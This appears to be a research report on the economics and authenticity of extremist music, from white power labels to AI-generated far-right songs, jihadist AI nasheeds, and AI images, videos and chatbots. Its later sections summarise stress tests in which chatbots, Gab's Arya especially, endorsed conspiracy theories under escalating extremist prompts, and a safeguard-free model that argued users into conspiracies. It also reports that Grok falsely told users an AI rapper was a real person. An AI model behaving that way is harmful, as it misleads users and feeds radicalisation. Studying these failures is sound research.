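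Estimates for Pierce's years were much higher. In March 2000, the Los Angeles Times printed the label's own forecast. At about the same time, the Anti-Defamation League extrapolated an estimate from a reported number of daily orders, in a text now published as *Deafening Hate* (2013). An encyclopedia entry, *Resistance Records*, gives a later ADL figure, and Time reported what people who monitored hate groups believed. Only SPLC's *Against the Wall* gives monthly takings, and it was written in 2003, when the business was collapsing.

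| Period | Estimate | Who made it | Why it may be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $300,000 in sales | The label's leaders | They were promoting the label |
| 2000 | At least $750,000 in CD sales | The label's managers | It was a forecast |
| 2000 | Up to $1 million in sales | ADL | It requires 50 orders every day, at about $55 each |
| 2001 | About $1.3 million in gross revenue | ADL | It may cover the whole National Alliance |
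| About 2001 | More than $1.5 million a year | Monitors quoted by Time | Time gives no method |
| March 2002 | Almost $50,000, in the label's best month | SPLC | SPLC does not say where it got the figure |

If the last figure is right, the label never took in more than $600,000 in a year. SPLC's *Neo-Nazi National Alliance Struggles to Survive Under New Chairman Erich Gliebe* reports that music sales quadrupled between spring 2001 and summer 2002, so spring 2001 sales would have been at most about $12,500 a month, or $150,000 a year. The million-dollar estimates for 2000 and 2001 were probably several times too high. The label wanted to look successful and the monitors wanted people to take it seriously, so neither had much reason to prefer a low number.

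By spring 2002 the National Alliance took in more than $1 million a year from members' dues, book sales and music. Later writers have credited most or all of that to its record label. Pieslak's *How Online Digital Music May Have Contributed to the Decline* puts Pierce's income from online CD sales alone at more than $1 million a year. SPLC's *Neo-Nazi Music Distributor's Leaked Customer Data Provides Identities and Insights* (2024) puts the Alliance's earnings at close to $1 million, largely from records.

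Even at a few hundred thousand dollars a year, the label could help fund a political organisation. By 2002 the Alliance had 17 paid national staff, about twice as many as two years before, and was finishing a building with seats for 400. In five days that June its members handed out 70,000 leaflets. Dues and music sales paid for staff, who produced propaganda that brought in more members and customers.

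The label's success lasted only a few years. At a private meeting in April 2002, Pierce and the label's manager, Erich Gliebe, insulted the members of other racist groups, whom Pierce called "freaks and weaklings". SPLC published the remarks that September, two months after Pierce died. Many white supremacists boycotted the label, whose main customers were skinheads, and in July 2003 it took in less than $7,000. By then Gliebe was running the Alliance, which was spending more than it earned and had cut its staff by nearly half. Customers had bought records partly out of loyalty to a movement, and many stopped when its leaders insulted them.

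### Free copies and smaller pressings

Pieslak attributes the decline of America's racist skinheads to the end of the CD. In this account, CD sales funded the labels, the labels supported the bands, and the bands played the shows where members met and recruited. When listeners moved to downloads and streaming in the mid-2010s, the income disappeared and the shows became rarer.

Resistance Records, the biggest American label, had lost most of its sales by 2003 because of a boycott and bad management. In September 2014, SPLC's *Music, Money & Hate* called the label a shadow of its former self. File sharing had been under way for years by then and probably did some of the damage, but it cannot be the main reason the label failed.

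The evidence from Germany is better because its labels survived. Ritzmann and colleagues report that the typical pressing fell from 3,000–5,000 copies around 2000 to 300–500 by 2021, while labels still put out about 100 releases a year. They attribute the fall to illegal downloads and young people's move to streaming. At the American margin of $13 a copy, a release of 4,000 copies would bring in $52,000 before recording and other costs, and one of 400 would bring in $5,200.

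Paid downloads hurt the extremist music business less than free ones did. In 2014 Apple's iTunes store paid sellers about $7 an album, roughly half the margin on a CD, but they had no discs to press or post. The SPLC found at least 54 racist bands in the store and thought iTunes might revive the business, but it had no sales figures. Listeners then moved to streaming, and Ritzmann and colleagues describe the German bands' earnings from Spotify as hardly worth mentioning.

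German labels now sell to collectors. They issue the same record in several colours of vinyl, with numbered covers or in wooden boxes, often in runs of 100 to 300, and they also sell clothing. These products depend on fans who want to own something connected with a particular band.

Concerts earn money too, but usually not much. Ritzmann and colleagues estimate that the organiser of a song evening for 50 people could make at most €250 and could lose €550. A concert for 200 to 250 people could make up to €2,900 or lose up to €2,750. Organisers do well only when friends provide the venue, the beds and the labour.

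Big festivals can bring in a lot of money. In July 2017 almost 6,000 people came to one in Themar, a small town in Thuringia. The researchers estimate that 5,500 of them paid €35 each, and that sales of beer, sausages and T-shirts raised total revenue to about €312,500. The organisers registered the festival as a political assembly and described the entrance fee as a donation, which spared them most of the tax, and the researchers assume that the staff worked unpaid. Later that month, at another festival in the town, the activist Axel Schlimper told the crowd, "The only means we have to build structures is commercial success."

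Those structures include buildings, and in January 2021 the German government knew of 174 properties that right-wing extremists used, 69 of which they owned. Some contain concert venues, rehearsal rooms or recording studios, so money from music has helped to provide places to perform and record it.

AI-generated songs cannot easily earn this kind of income, because festivals need performers whom thousands of people will travel to see, and collector's editions need bands whose releases people collect.

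### Danny Bones

The best-documented attempt to make money from far-right AI songs is Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper who first appeared in late 2025. The Node Project created him and stayed anonymous until August 2026, when Williamson and colleagues named its two founders. Both confirmed their roles.

Denver Bamber is a music producer from Greater Manchester who works mainly with black British rappers. His songs had 120 million streams in 2025, and he charges new artists £500 for a package that includes recording and advice on their image. Theo Blackledge is an animator from Liverpool who has edited videos for grime artists. Both had been making rap music and videos for a living, which helps explain why Danny Bones looked and sounded more professional than most AI-generated performers.

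By August the character had more than half a million Spotify streams, 4.5 million YouTube views and nearly 100,000 Instagram followers. An album had come out in June. In the songs, the character blames immigration for Britain's decline and, in one, asks whether Jews run the world.

The largest known payment came from a political party, Advance UK. The expense return of Nick Buckley, its candidate in the Gorton and Denton by-election in February 2026, shows that the party paid Bamber's company £4,000 for "videos". The Node Project also sold Danny Bones T-shirts for £35, modelled by the rapper and by Amelia, a character the far right had taken from an anti-extremism game. Nobody has published the number sold. By 9 August, the project had collected just over £2,000 from 143 supporters, about £14 each, through Buy Me a Coffee, a website for donations and memberships.

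Bamber describes all this as "an art project" by "two working-class lads", and the lyrics as deliberately provocative political art. He says the rapper calls himself far right in one line to reject political labels, and that the line about Jews is only a question. He also denies that any party controlled the project, and says the £4,000 was for work unrelated to Danny Bones.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's report in March that the Node Project and Advance UK had both confirmed the party paid for its main campaign video. The video used the instrumental from one Danny Bones song, and its narrator spoke a line from another. Both statements can be true if the £4,000 paid for different videos, but then the party also paid the project a further, undisclosed sum.

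The denial of party control is more convincing. The character's X account also praised Restore Britain, a rival party, and the project carried on after Advance UK ceased to exist in July. So far the evidence shows that Advance UK bought a service, but not that it decided what Danny Bones rapped about.

The income soon came under threat. TikTok had blocked the project's account in March after questions from the Bureau. In early August, after further questions from the reporters, Instagram deleted both of the project's accounts and TikTok banned it again, citing hate speech and unlabelled AI content. On 11 August the project wrote on X, where it kept its account, that payment processors were dropping it. It did not name them, but losing them would make it much harder to sell T-shirts or accept donations. Spotify's reviewers had found in March that the songs broke no rules, but the company announced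 that from September it would label AI artists and leave them out of its recommendations by default.

### Half a million streams, counted in CDs

Spotify divides a pool of revenue in proportion to plays, so it pays no fixed price per stream. A song must reach 1,000 streams within a year to earn anything. Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (2026) puts the average at roughly $0.003 to $0.005 a stream. Fortune (2024) reported a slightly lower figure from the singer Sevdaliza, $2,500 per million streams.

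Half a million streams at $0.004 each earn $2,000. A label that made $13 on each CD would have earned the same by selling 154.

| Payout per stream | Income from 500,000 streams | CDs that would earn the same at $13 each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0025 | $1,250 | 96 |
| $0.003 | $1,500 | 115 |
| $0.004 | $2,000 | 154 |
| $0.005 | $2,500 | 192 |

The calculation assumes that every song passed the threshold and that no distributor took a share, so the real income is probably lower. Even the highest figure is less than half of what a German label could make today from pressing 400 copies at the American margin.

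Streaming earns a song's makers very little. At $0.004 a stream, a listener would have to play 3,250 songs to bring in as much as one CD sale. Burdi's ideal fan, who played the same song five times a week, would earn the label about $1 a year.

Resistance Records took in almost $50,000 in its best month. A group would need about 12.5 million streams in a month to match that. At its near-peak rate of about 200,000 plays a day, the Dutch asylum song would have earned about $24,000 in a whole month, but it did not last the month.

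Cheaper production cannot restore the old profits, because fans mostly no longer pay the $15 they used to pay for a CD. In 2000, a label already kept about 87% of the price of each CD it sold directly, so cutting costs further would have helped much less than finding more buyers.

### Payments from Meta

Some platforms pay people for posts that attract attention, so extremists could earn money even if nobody buys their songs. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports an Australian ABC News investigation that found Meta had paid far-right accounts through Facebook's invitation-only monetisation programme. Hugo Lennon, a white nationalist with ties to neo-Nazi groups, had been paid since September 2025. The page of *The Noticer*, a white supremacist website that even X had banned, had been earning money since November 2025.

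Nobody knows how much either of them made. The programme paid nearly $3 billion to 16 million accounts in 2025, an average of about $190 each. Accounts that provoke many comments probably earn far more, and Kaz Ross, who researches right-wing extremism, argues that Meta's business model rewards engagement. Neither case involved music. A popular AI song could presumably earn money the same way, but only if the platform admitted its maker. YouTube had not admitted the Node Project to its equivalent programme, so the project's 4.5 million views there earned it no share of advertising money. TikTok said it was not paying the project either.

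### A small income for the makers

The known income from Danny Bones comes to about £7,500 over roughly nine months: £4,000 from Advance UK, just over £2,000 in donations and, at about $1.30 to the pound, some £1,500 from Spotify. This excludes T-shirt sales and any undisclosed fee. Split between two founders and anyone else who worked on the project, it would be a modest second income. If Bamber is right that the £4,000 had nothing to do with the character, the known total falls to about £3,500.

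In the older scene, the National Front and the National Alliance used music sales to help pay for politics, whereas Advance UK spent political money on videos. There is no public evidence that the Node Project passed any of its income to a party or movement, and income on this scale could hardly have paid one employee, let alone 17.

An organisation with loyal supporters could still use AI songs to advertise its own T-shirts, events and memberships, and receive the profit directly, much as Pierce did. But its income would depend on supporters being willing to pay, as it would without AI. The organisation would also need a way to take payments, which the Node Project seems to have been losing.

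The only AI music income large enough to fund a movement came from fraud. Michael Smith made about $8 million by using bots to stream his songs, which needed neither a message nor real listeners. Nobody has reported an extremist group doing the same, but a group that did would be using AI music to raise money through crime, as others once did by robbing banks. The evidence so far suggests that openly political AI songs earn individuals small incomes that depend on a few customers and can disappear within a week.

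## Authenticity: whether it matters that no one is singing

The white power labels that still make money depend on fans who care about particular bands and want to believe those bands mean what they sing. Authenticity is listeners' belief that a song sincerely expresses the life and convictions of whoever is behind it. Software has neither, and some extremists dismiss its songs as fake, but many listeners never find out who or what is singing, and others know and don't mind.

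### "Someone real"

Corte and Edwards take their account of authenticity from Simon Frith, a British sociologist of popular music. Frith argued that fans mainly separate good music from bad by asking whether it is authentic, meaning that the artist expresses genuine feelings without bending to commercial pressure. He also thought this authenticity was a constructed myth. Nobody can hear a singer's motives on a recording, so listeners infer them from interviews, record sleeves, the label's reputation and what other fans say.

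White power labels worked hard to present their music as authentic. In 2002 Resistance Records' website asked whether it was better to hear "a fake do something for money" or "someone real". William Pierce told customers that they were more than consumers of a product. Other websites claimed that the bands were giving up millions by refusing to dilute their message. Promoters also treated exclusion as proof of honesty. In Europe they stressed that their records and concerts were illegal, and in America they warned that similar bans were coming.

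Corte and Edwards suspect a simpler explanation, that the bands could not have competed with the big record companies even with mild lyrics. The claim to be uncommercial is also hard to reconcile with a margin of $13 a disc.

The maker of an AI song can easily claim to be uncommercial and persecuted. He can give the song away, and if a platform deletes it, he can cite the deletion as proof that the song is true. Sincerity is harder to claim, because AI separates several things that a band offered its fans together.

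Authenticity can mean sincerity, where the author believes the words, or human performance, where a person sang and played. Fans may also expect membership, where the people behind the music belong to the group it celebrates. Ian Stuart Donaldson of Skrewdriver offered all three. A session guitarist who plays on a racist record for the fee provides only the performance. JW, the man behind the Dutch asylum song, may well have meant every word, though software did the singing.

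Fans of the older bands did not require all of this from everyone involved. Skinheads bought records from Herbert Egoldt of Rock-O-Rama for years even though he cared little about politics, but they were much less forgiving about ancestry.

### The owner of Panzerfaust Records

Panzerfaust, the Minnesota label behind Project Schoolyard, closed in early 2005 after its customers learned that its owner, Anthony Pierpont, had a Mexican-born mother. Rumours about him had circulated for a decade. SPLC's *Panzerfaust Collapses Amid Aryan Purity Debate* describes a rally in Arizona in early 2004 at which security guards threw out a teenager for "not being white". Several skinheads pointed out that the boy's skin was lighter than that of Pierpont, who was selling CDs at a stall. Billy Roper, the leader of White Revolution, assured the crowd from the stage that Pierpont was white, and the argument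 died down. The label had its highest sales ever that summer.

On 30 November 2004 a police gang unit raided Pierpont's home, found marijuana and traces of cocaine, and arrested him. His business partner, Bryant Cecchini, had firmly denied the rumours until then, but now said he had found Pierpont's birth certificate. He also publicised messages in which Pierpont described sex with prostitutes in Thailand and, Raihala reports in *Racist record label closes over owner's race*, demanded that Pierpont take a DNA test. The Southern Poverty Law Center then published a photograph of Pierpont in a prison yard with friends who appeared to be Hispanic, and the label shut down within days.

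In *Drug arrest killed hate-music business, owner says* (Padilla, 2005), Cecchini blamed the business's failure on the drug charge as well as on customers' beliefs about his partner's ancestry. He also claimed that the company could have made almost $1 million that year, which is doubtful, since the Southern Poverty Law Center's chief investigator estimated the whole market at about $1 million a year.

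Cecchini also had a motive for questioning Pierpont's ancestry. He did so in public only after the arrest, when the two men had fallen out, and the label's website soon sent visitors to what seemed to be a new label and warned them that deals with Pierpont would be "acts of treason". The case therefore doesn't prove that the birth certificate alone would have closed the business, but it does show which accusation Cecchini chose when he wanted to cut his partner off from the scene. Pierpont later said, in SPLC's *Former Hate Rocker Anthony Pierpont Targets Old Colleagues In New Project*, that the questions about his "racial pedigree" had appalled him and that the FBI had warned him his life was in danger.

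Panzerfaust failed over whether its owner, Pierpont, belonged in the scene. The songs had not changed, and nobody accused the bands of insincerity or of not playing their own instruments. Doubts about Pierpont did the label little harm while people whom fans trusted, such as Roper and Cecchini, vouched for him. Those doubts destroyed the label once Cecchini stopped vouching for him and there was a document to support them.

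### Pieslak's argument

Pieslak's late-2024 article *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism* ("GAI" means generative AI) makes the clearest case that organised extremists will avoid AI music. Pieslak's premise is that an extremist organisation needs its followers to see it as legitimate. Pieslak thinks this applies especially to jihadist groups, since most of them say they want to build a state, and faked propaganda would make people ask what resources they really have.

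The next premise is that machine-made music undermines legitimacy. Pieslak mentions a Suno song that jokes about exercising for Hitler, and argues that it could never mean what Skrewdriver's music means because a machine created it. In this view, connections between people motivate extremists, and a machine can't offer them. Pieslak therefore predicts that most organised groups will avoid AI music until the wider culture accepts AI work as true art.

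Panzerfaust's collapse supports the first premise, since its customers left when they no longer believed that its owner was one of them. Pieslak's main evidence for the second is that extremists had shown little interest in AI music. Stormfront, a long-running white supremacist forum, had two threads about AI songs, with four participants in total. On Suno, a song with a title praising Hitler had 158 plays.

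The low play counts on Suno may reflect a dislike of the idea of a machine singing, but people may also have found the songs bad or never heard of them. Pieslak was writing within a year of Suno's public release, and Suno's play counts leave out copies posted elsewhere. Interest was much greater on 4chan, where Lopes counted thousands of posts about such songs in the same year.

Pieslak also quotes a Stormfront user whose account contradicts the second premise. He would imagine a song he had written, and the AI would make it sound "a million times better" than he had imagined. He found this terrifying but still thought of the song as his. The argument assumes that a song without a human performer also has no sincere author, but people who write their own lyrics and let Suno sing them may not see it that way.

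### What an "AI" label does to liking

Experiments on ordinary listeners test the second premise more directly. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, played four one-minute instrumental clips to 152 people online in September 2024. Two clips were calm and two upbeat. In each pair, Suno had generated one clip, and a producer at Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation, had composed the other from the same instructions.

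One group of listeners saw correct labels, a second saw the labels swapped, so that the AI clips appeared as human work, and a third saw no labels and had to guess. All three groups then said which clip in each pair they preferred.

| What listeners were told | Preferred the AI clip, calm pair | Preferred the AI clip, upbeat pair |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 41% | 37% |
| That the AI clip was human and the human clip AI | 72% | 50% |
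| Nothing | 69% | 39% |

The calm AI clip was much more popular when listeners believed a person had made it. The difference between the groups with correct and swapped labels was only just statistically significant.

In the calm pair, people who were told nothing chose much like people who had been told that the AI clip was human, because most of them had assumed the same thing. Of the 34 who preferred the calm AI clip, 32 had made this mistake. Only 14% identified the calm clips correctly, far worse than guessing, so many listeners shared a wrong idea of what human music sounds like. In the upbeat pair, 57% identified the clips correctly. Even listeners who strongly opposed AI in music preferred the AI clips two times out of three, probably because many did not recognise them.

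The labels had no clear effect on how well people thought each clip conveyed its mood. In every group, more than half chose the human music (61% with correct labels, 53% with swapped labels and 63% with none). An "AI" label may therefore make people like a piece less without changing what it makes them feel. Mendez cites an analysis of the 2025 German and Dutch elections, which similarly found that AI content still had an emotional effect on people who had correctly identified it.

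The experiment used only one AI clip for each mood, so the results may reflect those two clips more than AI music in general. One of the researchers works for Myndstream, which composed the human clips. The most important limit is that the music had no words, singer or politics, and nobody was asked to join anything.

The earlier studies that Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri review differ on whether labelling music as AI-generated changes how people rate it. In 2023 Zenieris found that people who knew which songs were AI-generated rated the human ones 80% higher, while people who did not know preferred the AI songs 67% of the time. In 2021 Tigre Moura and Maw found that knowing a piece was AI-made did not change people's ratings, although they had a poor opinion of AI music and little interest in buying it. That reluctance to pay would hurt a record label more than a propagandist who gives songs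 away.

In the 2025 survey of 9,000 people by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% could not distinguish AI music from human music. If listeners rate AI music lower only when they know it is AI-generated, most strangers who come across an AI-generated far-right song in a feed will not do so unless someone tells them. Members of a scene are much more likely to know, because they ask who the band is and want to see it play. This may be why AI music remains controversial in the German far-right music scene, and it suggests that Pieslak's second premise holds mainly for insiders.

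### SpongeBob and the battle hymns

Jihadist groups are a good test of Pieslak's prediction because they have religious rules about music. Their anthems are nasheeds, Islamic hymns that most Muslims who sing them use for worship. *Extremist Nasheeds* (Ismail, 2026) traces the jihadist kind to Islamist movements of the 1970s and 1980s. Religious scholars disagree about whether nasheeds are permissible, and jihadists generally accept only unaccompanied singing that does not resemble Western music. A nasheed with an AI voice therefore contains almost nothing that a person performed, whereas a rock band could use AI guitars behind a human singer.

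Jihadist groups value their songs, called nasheeds, highly. *Time to Stop the Music* (McDowall, Sharawi and Videnovic, 2026) quotes Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda leader, as writing in 2009 that a nasheed could spread to an audience "that you could not reach through a lecture or a book". Islamic State (IS) set up a unit to produce nasheeds in 2013.

In late 2024, Pieslak wrote that there did not appear to be any AI-generated jihadist music or recitation. He thought an official group would run a tremendous risk by using it, and he expected any that did appear to come from unaffiliated enthusiasts in chatrooms, whom he called "ji-hobbyists".

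Some already existed by February of that year, when *AI Jihad* (Siegel, 2024) described TikTok videos in which cloned voices of SpongeBob SquarePants, the cartoon scientist Rick Sanchez and the YouTuber MrBeast sang battle nasheeds. Siegel attributed them to affiliates or sympathisers of al-Qaeda and IS, and reported that some had hundreds of thousands of views. Voice cloning differs from AI song generation because it imitates a particular voice and need not produce a new song. But it also removes the human singer, which Pieslak thought would discredit the music.

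Siegel argues that labelling such videos as AI would do little, because nobody could think SpongeBob was a real fighter. The makers wanted attention, probably from children and teenagers, and a familiar cartoon voice attracted it.

Other supporters did care about the voice. In spring 2024 an IS supporter known as Hisad began posting news bulletins with AI presenters. Afghan Witness' *ISKP* (2024) reports that other users called the bulletins religiously forbidden, partly because they showed animated human beings and partly because the software had learned from "voices of disbelievers". They said non-Muslim voices must not recite the Quran or IS news, and urged Hisad to use his own voice. Hisad blurred the presenters' faces but went on using AI.

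Pieslak worried that people would find AI music fake, whereas these users worried about whose voices had gone into the AI. Like Panzerfaust's customers, they cared about who belonged to the group.

The objection was not universal. Supporters of Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's Afghan branch, made similar bulletins in May 2024 with an unblurred presenter in a Western suit. Thakkar and Speckhard, in *Caliphate AI*, found no religious criticism of these bulletins, only complaints that the speech and gestures were out of sync. One creator in an ISKP discussion group wrote that infidels had made the AI program, "but we must take full advantage of it".

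Organisations have been more cautious than their supporters, though less cautious than Pieslak expected. In June 2025, ISKP's English-language magazine called understanding AI a religious duty for every Muslim. According to *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI* (Harmouch, 2026), the magazine's publisher later withdrew the religious label, reportedly after other jihadist groups ridiculed it, but kept the practical advice. Posts on channels linked to al-Qaeda argued that relying on AI for religious research was a sign of ignorance. Al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate nevertheless used AI to translate its messages, though the messages remained its own.

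The documented AI nasheeds have come from supporters rather than official media units, as Pieslak predicted. Human recordings still serve supporters well. An Indonesian pro-IS community on Facebook that Ismail monitored from August 2024 to October 2025 released more than 70 nasheed videos, many with over 1,000 views. Its administrator translated existing nasheeds at members' request, and the videos used AI only for the background landscapes.

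But Pieslak's prediction gave too little weight to the hobbyists. Afghan Witness likewise thought in 2024 that AI propaganda would probably be a passing trend among younger IS supporters. ISD, a research organisation that monitors extremism, found 150 low-quality AI videos glorifying jihadist attackers on TikTok, with more than 5.4 million views between them (*Generation ‘Slop Jihad’*, 2026). It reports that jihadist groups had asked supporters to use AI responsibly and that younger supporters ignored the request. The videos show that an organisation's concern for its own legitimacy doesn't restrain people who don't take orders from it. They are not evidence of a large audience for AI nasheeds, because most of them placed attackers in football crowds, viral dances or cartoons, and some of the makers only wanted to provoke.

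Many who hear a nasheed on TikTok may never consider who sang it. VOX-Pol's *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok* describes users adding jihadist nasheeds to their videos as background sound, more for feeling and familiarity than for ideology. A generated voice could probably serve that purpose as well as a human one.

### After listeners learned the truth

Danny Bones is the best test of what happens when listeners learn that a singer is AI-generated. His makers hinted at this in their description of him, which promised words that sound as if they come "from somewhere real" while "nothing really is". In March 2026 reporters exposed him as an AI character whose makers worked for Advance UK. The party's leader, Ben Habib, showed no embarrassment. *Meet the AI Rapper Working for the Far-Right* (Williamson and Childs, 2026) quotes him as saying that the party's campaign video had gone down very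 well.

The audience did not disappear either. The rapper's Spotify streams roughly doubled between the exposure and August. Total streams can only rise, so how fast they rose matters more than the doubling. The first 250,000 had taken three to five months. Mendez found in June that the top track alone had close to 500,000, so the next 250,000 took about three months. Listeners were therefore playing the songs at least as often as before.

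The exposure publicised Danny Bones. Mendez reports that within hours the makers were offering £20 and £100 memberships and had released a new, more extreme track. Some of the extra streams surely came from curious listeners, and the next such character may not attract as much curiosity, because this was the first AI character with links to a political party that experts knew of. Some listeners may also not have learned that he was AI-generated, because X's chatbot, Grok, was telling users that he was a real person.

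Advance UK was also a poor test of what an extremist organisation will accept. It was a registered party less than a year old that wanted a video, and it had no scene whose members might object. Panzerfaust's customers might have shunned one of the makers just for working mainly with black British rappers. The project's later trouble came from platforms and payment processors, not from fans, which suggests its fans did not expect its makers to belong to any scene.

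Pieslak's prediction would face a harder test if an established group, with members, concerts and a history, adopted a generated song as its anthem. Such a group could avoid the problem by having its own singer perform a song written by software. White power audiences have never insisted that singers write their own material, and they are used to covers and borrowed tunes. If a member of the scene were singing, few people in the hall would have reason to ask where the song came from.

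## How far the comparison extends to images, videos and chatbots

Most of the doubts about AI-generated bands don't apply to AI-generated pictures, because people don't expect a picture to have a performer. Extremists also use AI to make short videos, translate old speeches and hold conversations. How much white power music can predict about these formats depends on how many of a song's useful features they share.

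Songs helped the movement because fans played them repeatedly and felt something before anyone explained the politics. A chorus made a slogan easy to remember, a crowd could shout it together, and a label could sell the record.

| What made songs useful | AI images | Short AI videos | Translated speeches | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A glance, though stickers stay up | Mostly one viewing | Short clips that people repost | Daily use, but new words each time |
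| Emotion | Pride or threat | Mockery or threat, often with music | The voice, with music | Attention and agreement |
| Slogans | Text on the picture | Sometimes | Lines from the speech | None that users share |
| Group performance | None | None, only comments | None, only comments | None |
| Something to sell | Stickers | Commissions on other goods | Nothing known | Subscriptions, which pay the company |

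### Stickers and blond families

The AI images most like records are those sold as stickers. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by the monitoring team of the German organisation Violence Prevention Network, describes a far-right Instagram account with 24,000 followers. Its pictures show proud blond men and women, mothers with children and sneering migrants, with white text on a blue background. An online shop sells the pictures and their slogans as stickers. The team believes the maker is an activist in the Identitarian Movement, a European far-right network, and links the activist's media company to AI material in Alternative for Germany's election campaign and to the AI video for a song about deportation.

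Someone who buys a sticker and puts it on a lamp post has acted for the cause, and regular passers-by see the slogan many times. But stickers don't give a crowd something to perform together, as songs do. Violence Prevention Network gives no sales figures.

The team also describes an Islamist account with about 1,600 followers and a conspiracist one with more than 410,000. All three accounts could make pictures equally cheaply, yet the largest had about 250 times the following of the smallest, so cheap production doesn't explain the difference in their reach. The team chose these three examples and presumes that AI made the pictures.

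Image generators may also tone down extremist material by default, as white power labels deliberately did with their lyrics. Crichton and Torres (2026), in *Re-generating hate*, turned extremist images from Telegram and X into text descriptions and had commercial image models recreate the images from those descriptions. The models often dropped the most explicit markers but kept the underlying bias, which makes the pictures easier to show to outsiders.

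AI-generated content doesn't have to look real. Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describes obviously fake pictures of tall, muscular white Irishmen that far-right groups shared during riots in Dublin. The pictures still showed supporters an idealised image of themselves, so authenticity seems to matter less for pictures than it did for bands.

### Racist videos and air-fryer liners

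Video reaches far more people. *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, by CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, analyses 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that the organisation had judged antisemitic. The posts had more than 30 million views, an average of about 98,000 each. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube carried 79% of the posts.

All but about five of the posts dated from June 2025 or later. Google's improved video generator, Veo, became available in Britain that May, so better tools may explain the timing. CyberWell selected the posts, so they don't show how common such material is. Engagement also varied widely around the average, since Instagram carried a quarter of the posts but 65% of the engagement.

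Platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, some after hundreds of thousands of views. The share removed ranged from 88% on TikTok to 20% on X. Those that stayed up mostly relied on jokes, stereotypes and coded language. Ultima Thule's patriotic albums had a similar advantage over openly racist records. About a fifth of all the posts contained violent rhetoric tied to particular events. Like songs about a riot, these posts go out of date, and viewers have little reason to return to them.

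Accounts that post racist AI videos can earn money from unrelated goods, whereas extremist record labels sold the music itself. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) describes AI videos with almost 8.5 million views in total, some showing attacks on migrants in small boats. One video had nearly 4 million views. The reporters found 11 accounts that had posted racist AI videos and also listed goods such as iPhone accessories, energy drinks and air-fryer liners on TikTok Shop, where a seller can earn a commission of up to 20%. TikTok said that three of the accounts had made sales.

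In the older music scene, fans bought the propaganda itself, usually from someone in the movement. On TikTok, racist videos attract customers for unrelated products, and their makers may have no political aim. Herbert Egoldt of Rock-O-Rama also made money from politics he cared little about, but he needed bands who believed in them. A video maker needs only AI software, so the supply of racist videos no longer depends on the number of committed racists.

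Political merchandise also still sells. The reporters separately found a retailer that had sold more than 200 T-shirts and hoodies with an anti-immigrant slogan for a total of almost £3,500, or about £17 each. This is more than the known donations to the makers of Danny Bones, but it is revenue before the cost of the garments and printing.

### Hitler in English

AI-translated speeches resemble songs most closely. Since January 2024, neo-Nazis have used voice-cloning software to make English versions of Hitler's speeches that keep the rhythm and tone of his voice. GNET reports that the clips usually last no more than 30 seconds and are often set to music popular with young people. By September 2024, they had more than 50 million views, according to ISD. One video, posted on X in February 2024, had nearly eight million views and was still available in October 2025.

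White power festivals kept songs and speeches apart, but these tracks use the speech as the vocal, so a listener hears the rhythm and the ideology together. Most English-speaking teenagers would not have understood a recording in German.

At festivals, newcomers could talk to the speaker afterwards. GNET argues that comment sections partly replace this contact, acting as an informal recruitment space where users praise Hitler and support one another. It reproduces YouTube comments insisting he was right, including some under a video that had been online for about a year. YouTube removed the videos and comments in October 2025 after receiving reports. The comments show that sympathisers gathered there, but GNET doesn't count them or trace anyone from a comment into a group. Some of the 50 million views must also have come from curious or horrified people.

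### The same tools in different movements

Extremist groups differ in how they use these tools. In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky compare four kinds of threat actor: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists including incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships), and networks that pursue violence without a clear political cause.

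Salafi-jihadist supporters preferred images of lions, armed horsemen and people at prayer, and largely avoided gore and human faces. They often added nasheeds so that followers would interpret the pictures as intended. Extreme-right users drew on memes and popular culture. They placed far-right terrorists in cute or absurd scenes, such as the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle, and typically added the number of people killed. Some of these visuals received many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. Crude memes were also common in the nihilistic networks.

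So the right musical comparison depends on the movement. Jihadists still use hymns to shape how the audience feels about an image. The far-right clips have more in common with Moon Man, whose makers also presented racism as a joke, than with Skrewdriver's anthems. Macdonald and Czerwinsky base this on material they observed and give no figures for how often each style appears. In a second article, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue that safety tests with a single general category of "violent extremist content" miss such differences.

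### Software that answers

Unlike a recording, a chatbot can answer questions, draw out a user's grievances and respond to objections, as a recruiter could. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, warns that extremists could use chatbots to engage potential recruits without human involvement, and that lone attackers could create chatbots that radicalise them.

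The ISD study *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how ten chatbots respond to extremist ideas. It used prompts about Jews, women and migrants that moved from early curiosity towards harmful action, and rated about 1,800 replies. Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. The nine mainstream chatbots gave about one in 30. Among these, companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones.

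The most common fault in the riskier replies was endorsing a conspiracy theory. Mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of 5 during a conversation. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently calmed conversations down. These results show what a user might read, but not whether anyone's views would have changed, because the researchers wrote the user's side themselves. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) doesn't involve real users either. In that study, one language model plays a survey respondent and another tries to push it towards extreme positions.

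### What the persuasion experiments measured

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's opinions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In one experiment, which used a model without its safeguards, average belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

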